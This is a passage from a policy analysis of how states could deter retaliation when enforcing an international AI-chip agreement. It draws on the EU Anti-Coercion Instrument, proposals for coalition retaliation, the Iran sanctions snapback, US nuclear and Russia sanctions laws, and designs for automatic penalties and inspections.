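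The Commission has also been working on a "solidarity instrument" to cushion companies against retaliation. This would fill a gap, but it would need funding while member states are arguing over the EU's next long-term budget, according to *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026).

### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument allows

The EU's main tool for threatening a joint response is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that took effect in December 2023. China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate reason for the law. Member states can't impose their own tariffs, because the EU sets trade policy, so a small member depends on the others to respond.

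Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion exists when another country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". Officials must consider how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern and tried in good faith to settle the matter first.

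This definition would cover most retaliation against a chip penalty. It includes failures to act as well as actions, so leaving export licence applications unanswered could count. Companies can also give evidence confidentially, which should help when they fear losing their next licence. But the Commission would have to show that the delay was deliberate and meant to change a policy. Retaliation that only punished a state for a decision it couldn't reverse might fall outside the definition.

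| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the measure | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Decide whether it is coercion | Council of member states, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
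| Wait before they apply | Commission | Normally up to 3 months |

A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments in effect vote twice, because the Commission may not adopt countermeasures if the committee fails to reach an opinion. The Commission can then go to an appeal committee.

If every stage took its full time, countermeasures would begin more than 15 months after the examination started, whereas car factories ran short of magnets within weeks in 2025. Fortune's *Macron urges EU to wield trade bazooka against Trump's tariffs* (2026) says activation would take at least six months, which is roughly the sum of the first two stages. But the time limits are maximums, so a determined EU could move faster. It could also adopt countermeasures in response to a threat, to take effect on the day the other country carried out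 the threat.

The EU could respond by raising tariffs, restricting imports or exports, shutting companies out of public contracts, limiting investment and financial services, or suspending protection for intellectual property. These countermeasures must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. These limits are sensible as law but weaken the threat. If Chinese restrictions cost Europe €10 billion and China thinks there is a 40% chance that the EU will respond with measures of the same size, China's expected loss is only €4 billion.

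### Two chances to use it

The EU doesn't appear to have used the instrument against anyone. In October 2025, when China announced its broad rare-earth controls, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged other leaders to consider it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU was ready to use all its tools. But the leaders didn't start the procedure, and within weeks China suspended the controls as part of its truce with the United States, which also benefited European companies.

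The next test came from an ally in January 2026, when President Trump threatened extra tariffs of 10% on goods from eight European countries that opposed his effort to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Macron called the instrument powerful and said Europe "should not hesitate to deploy" it. The Commission also said it was ready to reactivate tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which the EU had suspended after a trade deal the previous summer, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

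Euronews (2026) reported that ambassadors from all 27 members expressed solidarity with Denmark at an emergency meeting but looked for a diplomatic solution first. Trump withdrew the threat days later, before EU leaders met. After their summit, European Council President António Costa stressed the importance of preserving the transatlantic partnership, according to *EU leaders seek to preserve ties with US* (Hairsine and Hallam, 2026).

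The prospect of European retaliation may have helped. But share prices had also fallen, and Trump announced a framework for a deal on Greenland at the same time, so the episode is weak evidence that the instrument deters coercion. It was also unusually easy for the EU to recognise as coercion, because Trump had publicly stated the threat and its purpose.

### Why fifteen votes are hard to find

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, lists 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case affected only seven members, and 12 members don't appear in the dataset. In every case, the victims would have needed many votes from governments that weren't being hurt and might be hurt next if they helped.

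A majority is still possible. Governments can vote for a principle, and Lithuania gained support once Chinese pressure had spread to German companies. A vote on whether coercion exists imposes no penalty on the other country, but governments know it could lead to countermeasures. GTPO argues that they therefore worry about retaliation before it is a real prospect. It proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion exists, while governments keep control over the response. They would still face the harder vote, on how to respond.

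The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *The EU's geoeconomic gap* (2026) also attributes the problem more to members' different interests and exposure, and to complicated procedures, than to a shortage of tools. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, call the constraint "political, not technical". They credit October's agreement with Beijing, which capped exports of Chinese hybrid cars, to talks backed by credible leverage. If they are right, European threats can have some effect even though the EU has never used its strongest tool.

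France and Germany nevertheless want a faster instrument. In October they proposed a rapid response to the weaponization of trade, according to Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). The Commission planned to present a package on 9 December that included a "kill switch" against coercion, according to Euronews' *'Kill switch', diversification, connected cars* (2026). Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the new instrument would let the EU limit access to its market. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), it would probably also allow action before an investigation was complete.

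A separate draft tool would reduce dependence on single suppliers by adding tariffs to products for which China supplies more than 40% of EU imports, according to 观察者网's *欧盟对华憋新招* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Brussels news outlet. The Commission could act unless a qualified majority objected. Hesitant governments would therefore have to organise to stop a measure, whereas under the Anti-Coercion Instrument they only have to withhold their votes.

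These are still proposals. In October, *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (Eyal, 2026) found no consensus on what a trade cutoff would mean in practice. Zurstrassen and Schaupp warn that new tools may not work until well into 2027.

### Could China's targets band together?

The EU's instrument protects only its own members. *Collective Resilience* (Cha 2023) proposes a wider arrangement, in which countries that China has bullied promise to retaliate together if it acts against any one of them. They would restrict exports of goods for which China depends heavily on them. Their combined exports might matter enough to China, even though one country's alone rarely would.

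*Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, Cha's testimony to a US House committee, gives figures for this dependence, mostly for 2022.

| Exporting countries | Goods for which China depends on them for over 70% of imports | Over 90% of imports |
|---|---|---|
| 18 countries that China has targeted | Over $46 billion | Over $12 billion |
| G7 countries plus Australia | Almost 400 goods, worth over $37 billion | Almost 160 goods, worth $7.5 billion |

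Japan, for example, supplies over 90% of China's imported silver powder, which is used in solar panels. The United States supplies over 80% of China's imported Kentucky bluegrass seed, which is used for football pitches.

These sums are small beside China's total imports of about $2.7 trillion in 2022, though a small trade can still give leverage, as rare earths do for China while earning it only a few billion dollars a year. A bigger problem is that Cha measures dependence as a share of China's imports, not of everything it uses. If China makes 80% of some product at home and gets 90% of its imports from the coalition, a cutoff removes only 18% of its supply. Cha accepts that China could replace some goods with its own production, though at significant cost. China could also do without some of the items, such as whisky and fine brandy.

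A coalition could deter Beijing more effectively by threatening to cut off chipmaking equipment, jet engines or access to banks. But the penalty for chip tampering might already include some of these measures. If allies had stopped selling China AI chips and the machines that make them, they would have less left to deter retaliation. They could instead ban sales of new chips first and hold in reserve a ban on spare parts and maintenance for existing chipmaking machines.

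Drezner, whose earlier work showed how rivals resist sanctions, questions how much there is to deter, because most countries that China has targeted haven't changed their alliances and have made symbolic concessions at most. Cha's own examples include Norwegian leaders who refused to meet the Dalai Lama after China banned their salmon, and governments that kept quiet about repression in Hong Kong. These concessions fit Drezner's description, but similar ones would weaken chip enforcement, because keeping quiet about broken seals would be much closer to refusing a meeting than to leaving an alliance.

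Another worry is that joint retaliation would make trade worse for everyone. The international relations scholar Katada (2026) argues that countries should diversify and expand their networks instead of building a system of countermeasures, but ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* argues that diversification takes years and relies on private companies, which hardly consider political risks. Both seem right over different periods. A country may not need Cha's coalition in 2035 if it has diversified by then, but it can't diversify within a month of an inspection.

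Cha acknowledges that countries might free ride, letting others bear the cost of a threat that protects everyone. Suppose ten allies are deciding whether to join a retaliation that would cost each of them 1. Each ally that joins raises the chance of China backing down by five percentage points, and each ally values that outcome at 8. An ally would gain only 0.4 by joining, less than its cost of 1, so it stays out even though its joining would be worth 4 to the group. Cha proposes starting with the G7 and Australia, which are too large for China to pick off easily. This makes free riding less likely, but it leaves out Lithuania and most other small states unless the large ones agree to protect them.

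### An economic Article 5

Cha compares the plan to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. In 2022, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, proposed an "economic Article 5" that would commit democracies to help any of them facing economic coercion.

The comparison makes the promise sound firmer than it would be. Article 5 lets each NATO member take whatever action it considers necessary, which could be very little. NATO's promise is credible mainly because its members have spent decades planning together and stationing troops in each other's countries. An attack on Estonia would endanger American soldiers there from the first day, but an American chip company loses nothing when China blocks Lithuanian beef.

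A trade ally that joins in also loses money from the start. A government could promise to ban exports of silver powder to China, then face lobbying from its own manufacturers when the time came to impose the ban. The promise would be more believable than a general declaration of solidarity if the allies agreed beforehand which goods each would restrict and compensated the exporters.

### What existing groups promise

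Governments have formed several groups to deal with coercion or reduce their dependence on China. Their commitments are much weaker than Cha's:

- The G7's Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, launched in May 2023, commits members to warn each other early, share information, consult, and explore coordinated responses under their own laws.
- The Minerals Security Partnership, launched in June 2022, coordinates support for mining and refining projects. In February 2026 the United States launched a successor, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement.
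- The "Chip 4" brings together the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to discuss the security of the semiconductor supply chain.
- Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration that the United States and several partners signed in December 2025, promises cooperation on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips.

None of them obliges a member to retaliate on another's behalf or pay for its losses. The G7 platform is the most relevant to a chip dispute because its members could use it to agree that licence delays were really retaliation. The mineral groups could eventually make such retaliation less harmful. Cha considers such efforts necessary but "reactive and defensive", since they protect particular supply chains without making coercion more costly for China.

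Groups of chip-producing countries have a further difficulty, because their members face very different risks. If the United States designed a penalty, Taiwan would lose chip sales, and South Korea's memory makers could lose customers and put their factories in China at risk. Giving each member an equal vote would not even out these losses.

### Is the United States a reliable ally?

A coalition that includes the United States can threaten far more than one without it. But since the H20 reversal, allies have had reason to doubt that Washington would keep to a joint plan. An ally that joined an American chip ban could still face Chinese retaliation after Washington had made a deal.

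In the Greenland dispute, the United States itself threatened countries that a coalition would be supposed to protect, so European governments may now hesitate to depend more on American minerals or chips to escape Chinese pressure.

Washington could even trigger the EU's anti-coercion instrument while trying to enforce chip rules. If it threatened tariffs on the Netherlands to make it stop ASML from servicing machines in China, it would be using trade to force a policy change, which is close to the EU's definition of coercion. The United States could reply that it had a recognised security concern, and an agreed finding of tampering would make that reply much stronger. Such clashes are already a danger in sanctions policy, where Hlaváček (2026) warns in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* that new American legislation is heading for conflict with the EU's anti-coercion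 rules.

Cha's proposal could work without the United States, but the threat would be weaker. Europe, Japan and South Korea control important chipmaking equipment, materials and memory, but they couldn't match the pressure the United States can apply through the dollar or American chip designs. Some of their equipment also contains American technology, so the United States could restrict its sale even if they objected.

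### Sharing the cost of a chip penalty

Before inspectors find any broken seals, members of a chip agreement would need to settle who decides whether a state has violated the agreement, who covers the losses from retaliation, and how members respond to the retaliation.

A finding of tampering should come from the whole group. A common inspectorate could apply an agreed standard of evidence and give its report to every member at once, so that no single government has to accuse China. GTPO's argument about the Anti-Coercion Instrument also applies here. Whether someone opened a chip is a question of fact, so governments could leave it to inspectors and vote only on the penalty.

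A shared fund could then make it worthwhile for a small state to report a violation. In the earlier example, the reporting state gained 1.5 but expected to lose 3 from retaliation. If all ten members split that loss equally, each expects to lose 0.3 and still comes out 1.2 ahead. If the reporting state also pays its tenth of any compensation, the fund needs to cover only about 56% of the damage for reporting to be worthwhile.

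Members would have to pay into the fund before any retaliation began. The EU's quarrels over guarantees for Ukraine show how hard it is to divide a bill once some governments no longer want to share it. The fund should also pay out on evidence of harm, such as a sudden fall in exports or months of unanswered licence applications, because proving that Beijing intended the harm could take years. Some companies would claim for ordinary business losses, so the fund might cover only part of each claim. For magnets and other scarce parts, the agreement would need physical stocks and a rule for dividing them, since compensation can't restart a factory if the parts it needs are unavailable.

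In the same example, a joint response could help by making retaliation less likely. If it halved the chance of retaliation, the reporting state would break even without a fund. To be believable, the plan would have to name the goods each member would restrict and share the cost among their exporters. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) similarly argues for a clearer European framework that targets opponents' vulnerabilities and coordinates countermeasures with close trading partners. The EU's regulation already allows such coordination with countries outside the bloc, but doesn't guarantee it.

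If China had joined the chip agreement, it would be very unlikely to accept a clause organising the other members against it. The fund and the joint response would probably have to go into a separate pact among states willing to enforce the agreement. China might call that pact hostile, and it would have a point if members could use the pact in any trade dispute. Limiting the pact to retaliation that follows a finding by the common inspectorate would weaken that objection. It would also protect members from having to pay for each other's unrelated disputes, such as Lithuania's dispute with China over the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius.

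## Would automatic penalties remove the fear of escalation?

Allies can share the burden of retaliation, but someone still has to decide to punish, and the violator can try to frighten them out of doing so. An automatic penalty would remove most of that decision. Members of an agreement would set the penalty in advance, and it would take effect after a defined finding unless someone acted to stop it. Such a rule could make punishment much more likely, but it couldn't prevent retaliation, and governments have often found ways around similar rules.

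### Giving up the choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose a minister has the power to waive a ban on chip sales to China. China then has reason to keep threatening to stop exporting magnets, and carmakers have reason to keep urging the minister to give way. If the law allows no waiver, threatening the minister achieves nothing. Ruling out waivers works only if the violator knows about the commitment before it tampers and believes that nobody can undo it.

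In the earlier model, the enforcing state punishes only if it expects to gain more than it loses, including from retaliation. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on that comparison, so the chance of punishment after detection, $q$, could be close to 1 even if the violator threatens severe retaliation. In the example with invented numbers, with 80% detection and a penalty of 100, the violator would lose nearly 80 on average, well above its gain of 30.

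The harm from retaliation, $R$, stays the same. With $R=40$ and a 50% chance of retaliation, the enforcing state still ends up 5 worse off on average each time it punishes. The rule may still be worthwhile if the state rarely has to punish. If the rule cuts the chance of a violation from 50% a year to 5%, the expected loss from punishing is 0.25 a year, and the state avoids most of the harm from violations.

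The chance of retaliation, $r$, might fall a little, since a threat can no longer prevent the penalty. But the targeted state could still retaliate to get the penalty lifted, or because its leaders want to look firm at home. It could also make retaliation automatic. China's countermeasure laws now let officials choose whether to act, but a new law could require them to answer any chip ban with a magnet ban. Then $r$ would be 1, and the enforcing state would lose 45 to gain 20. Committing in advance makes sense for either state if the other backs down, but it is bad for both if neither can back down.

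### How the Iran snapback worked

The best-known automatic penalty is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which set out how the sanctions could return, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

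Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the resolution, a veto could instead restore the old sanctions, as Mishra explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto the continuation, so Russia and China could no longer protect Iran by themselves.

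The table also draws on Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) and Massoud's *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025) for the second vote.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August | France, Germany and Britain notify the Council of Iran's breach |
| 19 September | A resolution to continue the relief gets four of the nine votes it needs |
| 26 September | A Chinese-Russian proposal to wait until 18 April 2026 also gets four votes |
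| Night of 27–28 September | The sanctions return |

Snapback was automatic only once someone triggered it. Iran began breaking the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had abandoned the deal, but the Europeans waited six years to give notice, until about seven weeks before their power to trigger snapback expired. They wanted to save the deal, and snapback would have restored every suspended sanction at once, which was probably too harsh a response to Iran's small early breaches. Even after giving notice, they offered in September to allow more time if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

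Iran called the sanctions illegal and said it would suspend a new arrangement for restarting inspections. But its president said it would not leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite past threats by Iranian officials to do so. Iran had already cut back inspections after the Israeli and American strikes that June, so it's hard to say how much more harm its response to snapback did. A state caught tampering with chips could respond in the same way, since expelling inspectors does a state little harm and makes its next violation harder to detect.

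### In force, but for whom?

China and Russia deny that the sanctions returned. They say the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback, and that all the measures ended on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Most other Council members consider the sanctions binding, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

China and Russia couldn't stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they have obstructed much of their enforcement. The sanctions committee had no chair. In April 2026 China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected candidates for a panel of experts that would report violations. The panel never started work because appointments need consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). In August the Security Council still hadn't chosen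 its committee leaders for 2026, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National (2026).

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The United States has since sought a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

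The reversed veto covered only one decision, and the ordinary rules still applied to the others. The World Trade Organization has a similar gap. Its members adopt rulings unless all of them object, but appointments to its appeals body need consensus. The United States blocked those appointments until the body stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now often avoid a binding result by appealing. A chip agreement could guard against this by keeping inspectors in their jobs, and paying them, until the members agree on replacements.

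If some governments refused to apply a chip ban, it would be weakened less than the Iran sanctions, because many countries can trade with Iran but only a few can supply advanced chips or the machines that make them. Smugglers would still benefit from ports where officials considered the ban illegal.

### Wheat farmers and waivers

An American law, the Glenn amendment, also obliged the president to impose sanctions on countries such as India and Pakistan if they tested a nuclear weapon. Both did so in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed wide economic and military sanctions within days. The threat had deterred neither country, and Congress soon began to undo the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*.

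Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of American white wheat, and American farmers needed government-backed financing to take part in wheat auctions there in mid-July. The Senate voted 98–0 for a one-year exemption. Senator Mitch McConnell said that cutting off sales would make no difference to dinner tables in Islamabad, "but it sure will in Topeka". Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July (Medalia and Rennack, 1998, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*).

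In October Congress let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, including some older ones on Pakistan. Clinton used that power in November, citing "positive steps" by both countries, according to the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998). In 1999 Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to all the sanctions the Glenn amendment required, including the military ones it had left out in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush waived nearly all the remaining sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.

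Fear of retaliation had little to do with this retreat. Some senators worried that sanctions would destabilise Pakistan, and American companies wanted to do business in India, but the first exemption covered wheat. So automatic penalties can fail because of their direct cost alone, and a legislature facing closed car factories would be under much more pressure. Snapback is harder to undo, because lifting the UN sanctions again would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

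Officials can also avoid making the finding that triggers a penalty. The Pressler amendment of 1985 made punishment the default by banning most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents avoided the ban by certifying this while Pakistan was helping the United States against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush could not certify it and the ban took effect, as the Arms Control Association notes.

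### Three buyers of Russian weapons

The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 requires at least five sanctions from a list of 12 on anyone who knowingly makes a "significant transaction" with Russia's arms industry. But the executive branch decides which deals count, and the law sets no deadline for deciding.

| Buyer | Purchase | American response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Fighter aircraft and air defence equipment, delivered from December 2017 | Sanctions on the military's equipment department and its director, September 2018 |
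| Turkey | S-400 air defence system, delivered from July 2019 | Sanctions on the state arms-buying agency, December 2020 |
| India | S-400, ordered in October 2018 and delivered from late 2021 | None |

The United States punished China within nine months and Turkey, a NATO ally, after 17 months, but spared India, which it wanted as a counterweight to China. It sanctioned Turkey only when Congress was about to require it to do so with a second law. The minimum of five sanctions was probably more than any recent administration wanted to impose on India, and Congress had widened the president's waiver power in 2018, partly with India in mind.

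The Chinese case is more encouraging for supporters of automatic chip penalties. The law led Washington to sanction a department of the Chinese state, a step it reportedly avoided over Salt Typhoon. China recalled its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponed military talks, but it didn't cut off any mineral exports. It had not yet built its modern export control system, though, so it might respond more harshly now. The sanctions were still causing trouble in 2023, when the department's former director became defence minister and China refused to let him meet his American counterpart while they remained in place.

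### Smaller penalties and deposits

A government is more likely to impose a penalty whose consequences it can bear. In the invented example, suppose it would impose a penalty of 100 only 30% of the time, but a penalty of 50 90% of the time. If 80% of violations are detected, the violator's expected loss is 24 under the larger penalty and 36 under the smaller one, so only the smaller penalty outweighs the gain of 30.

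An agreement could therefore set penalties that rise in steps. Refusing an inspection might stop new chip deliveries until the state let inspectors in. Proof of large-scale tampering might also stop maintenance, and the restrictions could tighten each month, without a new vote, until the violator handed over the altered chips. Fixing the conditions for relief in advance would make the penalties harder to bargain away, as the H20 restriction was. The steps should depend on what the violator stood to gain as well as on how many chips it altered, since a single altered chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

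Members could also pay deposits when they join and lose them if they cheat. Taking a deposit costs the enforcing states almost nothing, because no company has to stop selling anything. The money could also help pay for the shared compensation fund. To outweigh a gain of 30 from cheating, the deposit would have to exceed 37.5 if the chance of detection is 80%, or 60 if it is 50%.

Whoever holds the deposits could become a target, as Belgium and Euroclear have over Russia's frozen reserves. The holder would have a stronger legal position than they do, because the violator would have agreed to the terms. Members could also spread the money among several central banks. But losing $50 billion won't deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret AI model, so deposits are better suited to smaller violations.

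Computing power could also serve as a deposit. In one version of the flexHEG design, chips need a licence to operate, so members could issue short-term licences and refuse to renew a violator's. The violator's other governed chips would then stop, though the ones it had tampered with might keep running. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in such a mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. States would probably want strong protection against that before their hospitals or armed forces relied on licensed chips.

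### Who makes the finding?

Automatic penalties work best if the governments that fear retaliation don't control the finding that triggers them, which is another reason to leave it to a common inspectorate. The agreement could define in advance which results, such as a given number of broken seals or missing chips, trigger which penalty. Members might still be able to block the penalty, but only by a large majority. Automatic penalties would give the violator more reason to threaten the inspectors and their laboratories, and inspectors might hesitate to report results they knew would start a trade war. Asking them to report only physical facts would help, because they wouldn't have to accuse anyone.

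*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves much more to governments. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would require the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. If the Council found a violation, Article XI would let it demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", but wouldn't require it to do any of these. The draft's requirement to switch off unverifiable chips is closer to an automatic penalty, because it depends on an assessment by the agreement's technical body.

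### A promise not to hit back

Article XII of the draft tries to reduce retaliation directly. It allows a state to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publicly say under what conditions it would stop. In return, the parties promise not to treat "measured" actions as provocative, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions.

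In the model, this promise would lower $r$, whereas an automatic penalty raises $q$. But the targeted state would probably have just broken its other promises in the same agreement, and it could deny that the action was measured. The promise might still influence other countries, because retaliation would be a second violation and would make the state's claim to be a victim less convincing.

The draft's ban on reprisals also doesn't seem to cover retaliation for trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans, because the draft lists these as steps that should normally come before Protective Actions. A state could be forbidden to retaliate for an air strike on its data centre but free to stop magnet exports over a chip ban. Extending the ban on reprisals to cover ordinary penalties would be an easy improvement, though it wouldn't make the ban much easier to enforce.

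### Punishing an innocent state

A government that can choose whether to punish can wait when the evidence looks doubtful. An automatic penalty removes some of this protection against punishing an innocent state. An innocent state would be angrier than a guilty one and would have more sympathy abroad if it retaliated.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from obeying the rules if it may be punished anyway. If $f$ is the chance that inspectors wrongly find an honest state guilty, the condition for tampering becomes

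$$G > (d-f)qS.$$

With certain punishment and the earlier numbers, tampering becomes worthwhile once $f$ exceeds 50%. No agreement would survive that many errors, and even far fewer could cause trouble. Suppose a state tampers on a large scale in 5% of years, and inspectors catch it 80% of the time but wrongly accuse an honest state 2% of the time. Over 1,000 years, they would make 40 correct accusations and 19 false ones, so an accusation would be right only about 68% of the time. That is below the minimum of 75% certainty the enforcing state needed in the earlier example with milder retaliation.

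A second examination would help a great deal. If another laboratory with the same error rates had to agree, there would be 32 correct accusations and less than one false one. Detection would fall from 80% to 64%, but the expected penalty would still be about 64, twice the gain from tampering.

This assumes that the two laboratories make independent mistakes. A faulty batch of seals could fool both, and so could a third country that broke the seals to start a quarrel between its rivals. Aarne and Petrie propose randomly assigning newly made guarantee processors to testing facilities and having someone other than the manufacturer test them, ideally an international body, several member states or both. An inspectorate could do the same with suspect chips, which would make it harder for one government to arrange a false result.

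Checking takes time, and the draft agreement allows little. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council would review Protective Actions for misuse, but a review can't undo an air strike. That is a reason to start with penalties that members can reverse. A first positive test could trigger a 30-day suspension of chip deliveries while a second laboratory examined the chips, and members could compensate the state if it was cleared. A violator could spend those 30 days threatening everyone involved, but it would have less to gain from delay if the full penalty began on the 31st day unless the second laboratory had cleared it.
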